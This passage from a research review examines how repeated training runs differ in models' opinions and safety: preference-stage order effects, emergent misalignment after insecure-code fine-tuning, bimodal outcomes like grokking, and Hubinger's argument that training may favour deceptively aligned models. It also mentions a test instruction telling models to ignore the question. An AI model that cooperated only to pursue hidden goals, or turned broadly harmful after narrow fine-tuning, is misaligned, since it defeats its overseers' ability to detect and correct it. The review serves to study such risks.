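Variation between paths was much larger in some cases. The next table gives the average amplification on the covered party questions, in points on a 100-point scale. Positive numbers mean the model exaggerated the imbalance in the data from its last stage.

| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
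| SFT, DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

Swapping the order of DPO and GRPO changed amplification by 17 points on Llama. Seed-level variation can't explain this difference, because the standard deviation between seeds at a given mixture was only about 2 points for both orders. On OLMo, the difference was 4 points and the standard deviation for one of the orders was nearly 9, so chance could explain it. Amplification was higher with DPO last in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

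Liu and colleagues conclude that the order of the two methods matters. But only the last stage used imbalanced data, so swapping the order also changed which method was trained on it. A cleaner comparison is SFT then GRPO against the same path with a balanced DPO stage in the middle, because GRPO uses the imbalanced data in both. Adding the DPO stage reduced amplification by 4 to 11 points in all six comparisons on Llama and OLMo, but increased it by 1 to 5 points on Qwen. Even a stage trained on balanced data can therefore change the effect of a later stage, and the direction of the change depends on the base model.

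A possible reason is that DPO makes the model very confident. GRPO compares eight sampled answers to the same question and learns only from differences in their rewards. If the model gives one answer with a probability of 0.75, all eight samples will match about 10 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.99, they will match about 92 percent of the time, leaving GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues found very high confidence after DPO followed by GRPO, but they did not test this explanation directly.

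The same problem could make an unwanted preference hard to remove. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models an initial preference through SFT and kept the same mixture for every stage except the last, where they tried all 11 mixtures. A second round of SFT made every model neutral with a final mixture between 40 and 60 percent. DPO on balanced data left models close to their initial preference, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral.

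Combining DPO and GRPO preserved even more of the initial preference. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 starting models on Llama could not be made neutral with any final mixture, nor could 5 on Qwen and 8 on OLMo. When DPO came last, the counts were 3 on Llama, 7 on Qwen and 0 on OLMo. So a developer who knows only the final stage's data and method can't reliably predict even the average result.

Models with similar final scores also differed in how easily their answers changed. Liu and colleagues compared 297 versions of Llama with different training histories. One test added an instruction to ignore the original question and give the opposing party's answer. Among models trained in two stages that ended up favouring Democrats, this instruction reversed 39 percent of the Democratic answers if the first stage had left the model neutral, compared with 14 percent if the first stage had already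 made the model Democratic.

In another test, removing half of the weight changes from the final stage of training reversed 59 percent of the Democratic answers in models that had started out Republican, but only 1 percent in models that had been Democratic throughout. An ordinary test of opinions would not have distinguished the two groups.

### Did the models learn opinions or option numbers?

The study's main weakness is that the models may have learned which number to choose instead of which opinion to express. When Liu and colleagues showed the same models the answers in reverse order, the relationship between the training mixture and the agreement score usually reversed too.

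Suppose a question offers "1. Too much" and "2. Too little", and the training data favour "2". If the order is then reversed, a model that has learned the opinion will still choose "Too little", while a model that has learned to answer this question with "2" will switch to "Too much". The results look more like the second case.

Among other changes to the format, rewording the instructions had little effect, but replacing the numbers with letters weakened the influence of the training mixture, severely for some paths. In the religion data, the first group's majority answer had the higher number on 67 percent of the training questions, so a general habit of choosing high numbers would have produced some apparent agreement with that group.

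Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the models learned more than a response to numbered options. The researchers had pairs of "teacher" models with opposite preferences answer reasoning, general knowledge and mathematics questions, then trained smaller "student" models on those answers. The students shifted slightly towards their teacher's preference, even when trained only on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On average, students of opposing teachers differed by 0.015 to 0.056 on the covered questions, compared with 0.63 for the teachers. But the researchers also measured the students' preferences with numbered options, so a habit involving numbers could still have contributed.

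The small spread between seeds is therefore good evidence that runs learn the same response to a familiar test format, but much weaker evidence that they would take the same side in a conversation. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in three released instruction-tuned models that they had not trained. They gave the models the same questions in five formats, and when the options were reversed, the answers differed from those in the other formats about half the time.

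### Opinions in free-form answers

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models to write their answers rather than choose from numbered options. The 550 questions covered 11 topics and included "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At successive checkpoints during post-training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

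They call a change in these averages during training a value drift. They measured its size as the probability of a stance at the end of a stage minus its probability at the start. They also measured what fraction of the stage passed before the probability came close to its highest or lowest point.

The choice of SFT data had a large and rapid effect. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and most of the change happened in the first 9 percent of the stage. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

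A developer could have predicted this difference from the stances in the datasets. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset is meant to teach opinions, so a developer who wants to forecast a model's average stance should check the opinions in its general instruction data too.

Bhatia and colleagues report that later training on two common preference datasets did little to change the stances set by SFT. Most changes on abortion and immigration were about 0.1 or less, but support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

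The changes were probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar stances. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they trained the Llama model to prefer support for immigration, DPO raised the probability of support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

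When the SFT model rarely took the preferred stance, DPO moved it only part of the way there. This result does not depend on option numbers, and it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO preserves much of an earlier preference. But Bhatia and colleagues compare datasets and training methods, so their results help forecast a configuration's average profile, not the spread between its runs.

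### Emergent misalignment in 12 open models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on code with security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code for comparison. They planned to do this with two seeds, 100 and 200.

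Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. They measured the effect of insecure code by subtracting the insecure-code model's average score from the secure-code model's. They counted a model as misaligned on a given seed if insecure code lowered its score by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.05).

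The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
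| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither |

Of the 12 models, 11 have results for both seeds. Misalignment appeared on both seeds in two of them, on one seed in three, and on neither in six. According to the appendix, the twelfth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no misalignment on seed 100 and has no result for seed 200. The paper's main table includes it among the unaffected models, for a total of seven, while the text counts only six.

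Both models that were misaligned on both seeds have more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models also tended to show larger average effects, with a correlation of 0.67 when Schreiber and Goldstein included GPT-4o. They acknowledge that a few very large models may explain this correlation and that size is hard to separate from model family.

The choice of training data made more difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models scored significantly lower on the alignment test. Medical advice that endangers patients is much closer to the test's questions about harm, so it leaves less uncertainty than insecure code does about how a trained model will answer them.

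Other research also suggests that the rate of 2 in 12 applies only to this configuration. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which models pretrained on four different kinds of data all became broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A developer who changes the data slightly therefore can't assume the earlier recurrence rate still holds.

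Whether an effect recurred across seeds also depended on the behaviour measured. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the code-trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Their list of affected runs shows that insecure code reduced truthfulness on both seeds in four models and on only one seed in five others. Llama-3.1-70B was less truthful on both seeds but misaligned on only one. Qwen3-235B showed the opposite pattern.

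### One significant seed does not show that the seeds differ

Each p-value compares the insecure-code model with the secure-code model for one seed, so the three models with one significant result don't show that the seed decided whether the model became misaligned. To find out whether the seeds differ, we need to compare the effects for the two seeds with each other.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the effects were 0.99 and 2.06, a difference of 1.07. The p-value of 0.051 implies that the first effect had a standard error of about 0.51. If the second had a similar standard error, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.72 and a p-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence that the seeds differ. Even if the true effect had been 1.5 for both seeds, exactly one result would have been significant about a quarter of the time.

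A standard error of 0.51 is surprisingly large, because with 720 completions per model and scores between 0 and 10, it could not exceed about 0.26. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded some samples they marked as code, which may explain the discrepancy. Llama-3.1-70B is a base model, and base models trained on code may often respond with more code. If the two models had equal numbers of scored completions, the p-value implies that each had fewer than 200. The first result may have missed the significance threshold partly because so few completions remained.

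The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.5 for the difference between the two DeepSeek-V3.1-Base results. The clearest evidence of a real difference is from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Schreiber and Goldstein classify as unaffected on both seeds. Insecure code slightly lowered its score with one seed and raised it with the other. The two effects differ by 0.70, with an approximate p-value of 0.005. A strict correction for examining 11 models raises the p-value to about 0.05, so the difference could still be due to chance.

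Seven models have exact p-values for both seeds, so they can be tested together. The combined p-value is about 0.12, and most of the evidence comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The results neither establish a difference between seeds nor rule out a large one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was 1.36 points larger on the second seed, but the published p-values are too coarse to show whether that gap exceeds the noise.

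Even a clear difference between seeds would be hard to interpret, because each effect depends on two training runs and can rise if the insecure-code model gets worse or the secure-code model gets better. Reporting the insecure-code models' scores separately would address this. Training ten seeds of one model would also reveal more about between-run variance than training two seeds of each of five models.

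Repeated runs would also need to end at comparable points, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning on code. Two similar runs could look very different if training stops when one has just become misaligned and the other is about to. Changing the course of training may be less effective at limiting misalignment than stopping early. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training error.

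### Evidence from frontier developers' models

Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On the eight questions from the original experiment, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the model trained on secure code. This confirms that the average effect can recur when a different team repeats the experiment on a large commercial model, but it does not measure the spread between runs. Because the service returned only the finished model, they also could not compare how it changed during training with how the open models did.

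Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, as evidence that their own conclusion about SFT applies to safety as well as opinions. If SFT sets much of a production model's behaviour, a developer who repeated only the reinforcement learning, starting each time from the same SFT checkpoint, could miss much of the variation between runs.

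Liu and colleagues, Bhatia and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein all started from models that developers had already released, so their results exclude any variation from earlier training. Their only three-seed estimates of spread come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't use the range of 0.012 to 0.076 to estimate how much rerunning its full pipeline would change a model's opinions.

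## When does variation between runs become all or nothing?

Runs of one configuration can differ by degree, or they can fall into separate groups, as when some runs hacked their programming tests and the others solved the problems honestly. An outcome with two such groups is called bimodal. When the groups are far apart, the average across runs doesn't describe any of the resulting models.

### The spread of a two-cluster outcome

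Suppose a fraction *p* of runs acquire a behaviour and show it at an average rate μ₁, while the other runs show it at an average rate μ₀. The variance between runs is then

between-run variance = *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₀)² + *p*σ₁² + (1 − *p*)σ₀²

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations within the two clusters. The part with (μ₁ − μ₀)² comes from which cluster a run joins, and the rest comes from differences between runs in the same cluster. The table uses cluster averages of 0.9 and 0.1 and ignores variation within clusters.

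| Share of runs in the high cluster (*p*) | Average | Standard deviation | Chance that three runs all land in the same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 97% |

When *p* is 0.5, the average is also 0.5, and every run is about 0.4 away from it. Variation within the clusters adds little to this spread. A standard deviation of 0.03 within each cluster would raise the overall standard deviation from 0.400 to 0.401.

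The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, so the spread is greatest when a configuration is near a threshold, where runs are about equally likely to end on either side. If a change in the data or settings moved *p* from 0.5 to 0.95, the standard deviation would fall from 0.40 to 0.17. A developer therefore can't assume that similar configurations have the same spread.

If 95 percent of runs end up in the high cluster, a researcher who trains three runs will usually find all three there and see only the variation within that cluster.

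Reporting the median can hide a split between runs even when the sample includes runs on both sides. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical, using five seeds per configuration, and reported the median accuracy. Their best configuration, a vision transformer fine-tuned on random closed curves, had a median above 95 percent on each of three unfamiliar kinds of object, but one of its five runs did much worse. In the second-best configuration, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters, two of the five runs did much worse. No other configuration showed such a split.

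The median is the same however badly the runs in a minority cluster perform. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent.

*Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes a similar collapse in knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Three runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 48.7 points because one run scored 0.9 percent, which implies that the other two scored around 85. The failed run came in the last batch of experiments, so stopping earlier would have left only the two good results. The paper treats the collapse as real but the size of the spread as preliminary.

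### Competing rules of grammar

The mix of training data can determine whether runs split. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each dataset. The correct English rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, but a model could instead learn the simpler rule of moving whichever auxiliary comes first.

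Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into the same question. But for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the simpler rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The rules agree on every question in the training data. On sentences where they disagree, a model scores 100 percent if it follows the correct rule and 0 percent if it follows the simpler one.

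The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy. Some had a clause in the middle, between the subject and its verb, and others had a clause at the end. All runs scored 100 percent on the ordinary test, whichever statements they copied. Without any middle-clause statements, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. When all the copied statements had a middle clause, the runs strongly favoured that rule. With some mixtures, such as 10 percent end-clause statements, the runs that stabilised followed the rule either nearly 100 percent or nearly 0 percent of the time.

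This complicates the suggestion that a developer can look for ambiguity by counting the examples in which two values conflict. The questions in these datasets contained no conflicts, yet the runs agreed with each other when trained on some datasets and split when trained on others. Data from a different task determined the rule.

Many runs never settled. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy every 2,000 updates and calculated

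instability = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

Unstable runs swung between the two rules and often finished with intermediate scores. The two clusters are clear only without these runs, so a count of all runs would include a third group that follows neither rule consistently.

The variety of sentence structures also affected how stable training was. When the middle-clause statements had fewer than 5 different structures, the models memorised them and training was stable. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, runs reliably learned the correct rule. Qin and colleagues conclude that runs are least consistent when the data are too varied to memorise but not varied enough to teach a general rule.

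### Gradual changes in the odds of success

Researchers have debated why some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a language model reaches a certain size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the probability of learning such an ability rises gradually with model size, while each run either learns it or does not.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to high accuracy at a particular size. But the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was a sharp change between two and three layers, where successful runs first appeared. They think three layers is the minimum depth for the task, although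 most runs succeed only in larger models.

A gradual rise in the odds of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose the probability of success is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at four increasing model sizes, and a researcher trains one model at each size. About 54 percent of the time, the results will show a single jump from failure to success, which could occur at any of three points. About 39 percent of the time, a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

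Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in pretrained models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero. With 10 percent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, every run scored about 25 percent or higher.

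Guessing among four options gives 25 percent accuracy, so the split was mainly between runs that had learned to answer with a valid option and runs that had not. A multiple-choice test of values could split in the same way even if all the runs would express the same opinions in conversation. Checking how often each run gives a valid answer would help show whether this explains two clusters on such a test.

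Larger models were not always more consistent. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reliably learned the answer format. But when Zhao and colleagues repeated the grammar experiment, three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 percent, while six-layer models split between 100 and 0 percent. Apparently, only the larger models could fully learn either rule. In a counting task, widening the network first reduced the share of successful runs and then increased it, though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

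### Can scoring create the clusters?

A strict scoring rule can exaggerate a small difference between two runs, so that one looks like a success and the other like a failure. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right 67 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.95, it will do so only 13 percent of the time.

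Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much probability the models gave to the correct answers. For addition, they took the largest prediction error on any token in each answer and averaged these errors over the test. The runs still formed clusters. The MMLU runs did too, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of total training error across the same kind of runs had one peak, so the split was specific to the task.

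In alignment tests, a grader often reduces each answer to "aligned" or "misaligned", and researchers may then label a whole run by whether its score crosses a threshold. Reporting each run's underlying score shows whether there is a gap between the two groups or only a chosen threshold.

### Waiting for an attention pattern

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which determines how much information to take from each earlier token. A head's attention pattern is sparse when it concentrates on a few tokens.

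They used Pythia models with ten seeds at each of the five sizes in PolyPythias. In one task, the model saw a sequence from 1 to 9 followed by the same sequence up to 8, and had to predict 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten runs with 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten with 410 million, which would include the two outliers van der Wal and colleagues identified at 410 million. Runs of the same size learned the task at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

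The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one without changing its weights. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. Some improvement was guaranteed, because they had picked heads that each raised the probability of the right answer on the same prompt. Still, the result shows the earlier model could already do most of the remaining computation once it attended to the right tokens.

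The researchers trained small models on strings of 16 bits to study the search for a pattern directly. Each output bit depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even, and the model had to discover which three. Training error stayed flat for long periods and fell sharply whenever the model found the right inputs for another output bit. Runs with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Adding heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches separately.

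If the search has a constant chance of succeeding at each update, the share of runs that have succeeded after *t* updates is

1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

where τ is the average waiting time. This is a simplified model that Baherwani and colleagues did not fit to their data. With an average wait of 100,000 updates, 76 percent of runs would succeed within the 143,000 updates of a Pythia run. Halving the wait would raise this to 94 percent. In this model, the failed runs just need more time, and the two clusters exist partly because training stops before every run has finished searching.

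The attention experiments explain why learning can be sudden, but not why models learn a pattern earlier with some seeds than with others. The experiments tested simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Grokking and rounding noise

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network memorises its training examples but does little better than chance on new ones until, after much more training, it quickly learns to answer those too. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) studied this in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, using tasks such as giving the last digit of *a* + *b*. A run counted as having grokked if its accuracy on unseen examples ever reached 70 percent.

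The share of runs that grokked depended strongly on weight decay and the amount of training data. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Without it, 20 percent of runs grokked. At a setting of 0.1, 90 percent did, but at 1.0 none did. When the task was to give the last digit of *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, 4 of 10 runs grokked after training on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and all 10 did with 3,000.

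Ootani then trained models on the addition task with 300 seeds, running each seed once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. This changed the outcome for 49 seeds, of which 28 grokked only with four threads and 21 only with one. The total number of seeds that grokked rose only from 74 to 81. In a separate comparison of an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, 19 of 100 seeds changed outcome, while the totals were 86 and 85.

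Rounding therefore had no detectable effect on the overall rate of grokking, but it changed the outcome for about one seed in six. The seed still helped predict the outcome. Of the 74 seeds that grokked with one thread, 72 percent also grokked with four, compared with 12 percent of the other 226. Some of this predictive power may come from the data, because the seed also determined which sums the model trained on.

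Earlier, less controlled experiments suggested that the graphics processor cut the grokking rate from 95 to 45 percent, but this effect disappeared when Ootani compared paired runs across many seeds. Ootani leaves open whether rounding matters as much in larger models, where its effects might average out.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) offers some support for the idea that variation is greatest near a threshold. Kataria trained small networks on similar arithmetic, using ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the time until grokking was typically 8 percent of the average time, and was highest, at 18 percent, for a configuration near the boundary between those that grok and those that do not. The 18 percent figure comes from only one configuration and reflects variation in timing, not in the final outcome.

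The threshold differed between the two studies. In Kataria's networks, nearly every configuration with a weight decay of 1.0 or more grokked, whereas the same setting prevented grokking in Ootani's model. A developer therefore can't assume that a setting far from the threshold in one architecture is also far from it in another.

### Do values split in the same way?

These experiments tested arithmetic, answer formats, image comparison and grammar, not values, so extending their results to values is an inference. That inference is most plausible when the training data partly support two competing dispositions and each run settles on one. For example, one run might learn to defer to the user and another to follow a fixed rule, just as the grammar models learned one of two rules.

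Most of the direct evidence on values shows differences of degree. In Liu and colleagues' political experiments, the largest standard deviation between seeds, combined over 11 data mixtures, was 0.076. If one mixture had split its three runs between agreement scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the combined figure would have been at least 0.139, so no mixture produced a split that wide. But the training data covered the political questions directly, which makes a split less likely, and a rare cluster could easily fail to appear among only three seeds per mixture.

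Harmfulness after fine-tuning also varied by degree. Every run in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* ended more harmful than its base model, but by different amounts.

Emergent misalignment might be a better candidate for all-or-nothing variation if broad misbehaviour depends on a sudden internal change. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for such a change and found none that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin. The models' internal representations moved back and forth throughout training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. The final models could still form clusters, since runs can end in different places without an abrupt change that researchers can detect.

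## Does the path of training matter, or only the data and objective?

When identically configured runs reach different outcomes, the order in which each model learned things may have decided the result. Alternatively, the data, objective and architecture may fix the odds of each outcome, whatever path a run takes.

Alignment researchers use the term "path dependence" for how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of how training unfolded. When path dependence is high, small changes to the training process can produce a model that generalizes quite differently, whereas when it is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same solution.

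In a simple example of high path dependence, a model can learn four features. Learning A makes C easier to learn, and learning B makes D easier. C and D can't coexist, so a run that learns A first ends with C and a run that learns B first ends with D. If C is a willingness to accept correction and D is a tendency to deceive, a developer who finds one of them midway through training knows how the run will end. But if a fifth feature, E, appears late in training and replaces whichever of C or D the model learned, every run ends with E and the midway check is misleading.

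Path dependence covers several properties, including how much runs differ between seeds, how much a slight change in the setup matters, and how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one. These properties may not occur together. For example, runs could differ widely and their outcomes could still be unpredictable at the halfway point.

Some researchers object that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, so it makes little sense to ask whether machine learning as a whole has it. The experiments on grammar support this view. With the same architecture and objective, Qin and colleagues' models all learned the same rule from some datasets but split between two rules on others. Path dependence may also vary by trait within one set of runs. For example, McCoy and colleagues' BERT models differed widely on swapped sentences but all failed on passive ones.

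Path dependence is also easier to show than path independence. A single trait that changes with the training path is enough to show some path dependence, but to rule it out, researchers would have to show that the models behave alike on practically every input.

### Deceptive alignment under each assumption

The distinction matters most in arguments about a failure that ordinary tests can't detect. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training to look aligned, so that it can pursue some other goal later. During training, it behaves the same as a model that has the intended goal. This is an extreme case of underspecification, and Hubinger argues that only the biases of the training process can determine which model a developer gets.

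He assumes that training is varied and difficult enough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly:

- **Internally aligned** models have the intended goal built in.
- **Corrigibly aligned** models aim to find out what the developers want and do that.
- **Deceptively aligned** models have some other long-term goal and cooperate for the time being.

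Assuming high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many steps lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. He supposes that a model starts with proxies, rough goals that usually match the intended one, such as moving right in CoinRun. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these proxies before it learned that it was in training. He thinks this is unlikely because each refinement of a proxy improves performance less than the last, while learning about the world continues to improve it.

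To become corrigibly aligned, the model would have to replace its proxies with a pointer to what the developers want. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. The rule usually picks out the mother, but correcting all the exceptions takes many more steps. Deceptive alignment only requires one modest change, turning the proxies into long-term goals. The model can then work out for itself that cooperating now will serve those goals later, and it immediately performs as well as its understanding allows.

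After that, training puts almost no pressure on the model to change its goal, because a model whose goal is coins and one whose goal is stamps would cooperate equally well. Hubinger describes the resulting goal as whatever proxies the model happened to pick up early on. If he is right, two runs could both produce deceptive models with quite different goals, and comparing their behaviour in training would not reveal the difference.

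Under low path dependence, Hubinger ignores the training path and compares the finished models on simplicity and speed. Internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned models all need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ in how much information it takes to specify their goals. An internally aligned model must contain a complicated goal in full, and a corrigibly aligned one must contain an accurate pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model can have the simplest long-term goal available. It is slower, because it must repeatedly work out that cooperating serves its goal, but Hubinger doubts this will protect developers. He notes that the smallest networks able to fit their training data tend to generalize badly, so he expects developers to move away from methods that favour minimal computation.

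He concludes that training favours deceptive alignment under both assumptions, though he calls this his best guess and doesn't know how strong the tendency is. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, and grants that real training could lie anywhere between the extremes. He describes pressures that might act on a future model but doesn't measure how often training produces a deceptive one.

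Part of Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence is that a network that groks eventually learns the exact algorithm, regardless of what it did before. Ootani's later experiments weaken this evidence, because with most seeds the network had not grokked when training ended. Hubinger's other main evidence comes from experiments comparing training with random sampling.

### Training as a draw from a distribution

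Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether we can predict what training finds without considering the route at all. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the batch-by-batch procedure described earlier. They compared two probabilities for a function *f*, meaning a complete set of answers to the training and test questions, given a training set *S*:

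P\_SGD(*f* | *S*) = the probability that training on *S* from random initial weights ends in *f*

P\_B(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*) if *f* fits every example in *S*, and 0 otherwise

Here P(*f*) is the probability that random, untrained weights compute *f*, and P(*S*) is the sum of P(*f*) over all functions that fit *S*. P\_B is the Bayesian posterior. We could in principle estimate it by repeatedly drawing random weights, discarding every network that gets a training example wrong, and counting how often each function appears among the rest.

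Suppose that 7 in 1,000 random networks fit the data by tracking honesty, 3 in 1,000 fit it by tracking approval, and no others fit. P(*S*) is then 0.010, and the posterior probabilities are 0.7 for honesty and 0.3 for approval. The calculation doesn't use gradients or batches, so if training produces the two kinds of network with these same probabilities, the order of events during training doesn't affect the odds.

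In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. They used 10,000 training images and identified each trained network by its answers to 100 test images, which allow about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. They trained the network a million times and drew a million samples from the posterior. Drawing random networks and rejecting those that didn't fit the training data would have taken far too long, so they approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, the mathematical description of an infinitely wide random network.

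For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability in each case. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, on a small dataset of radar measurements, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that the preference for functions that generalize well is mostly present before training starts.

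An estimate within a factor of ten is very close when the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but it is too imprecise for many forecasts about values. If a developer calculated that 3 percent of runs would acquire a harmful trait, the true rate could be as low as 0.3 percent or as high as 30 percent.

The match was also weaker for rare functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96 percent of the posterior draws but only 97.70 percent of the training runs. The other 2.3 percent of runs produced functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws. If the two distributions had been identical, the shares outside the common functions should have been about equal. The trained networks also made slightly more errors, averaging 1.88 percent compared with 1.61 percent for the posterior draws. Training therefore seems to produce unusual functions more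 often than sampling from the posterior does, and safety researchers often care most about unusual outcomes.

Mingard and colleagues call such discrepancies second-order effects and found that they depend on training settings. With the Adam optimizer, changing the batch size shifted the probabilities, and changing the learning rate could offset that shift.

An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), suggests why training might resemble posterior sampling. The random choice of batches adds noise to each update. If that noise were equally strong in every direction and constant during training, SGD would behave like a standard physical process for sampling from a posterior. When scaled correctly, that process visits each low-error region in proportion to the Bayesian evidence for it, which favours broad regions over narrow ones. Real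 gradient noise doesn't generally meet these conditions, so this explains only an approximate resemblance.

### Very wide networks

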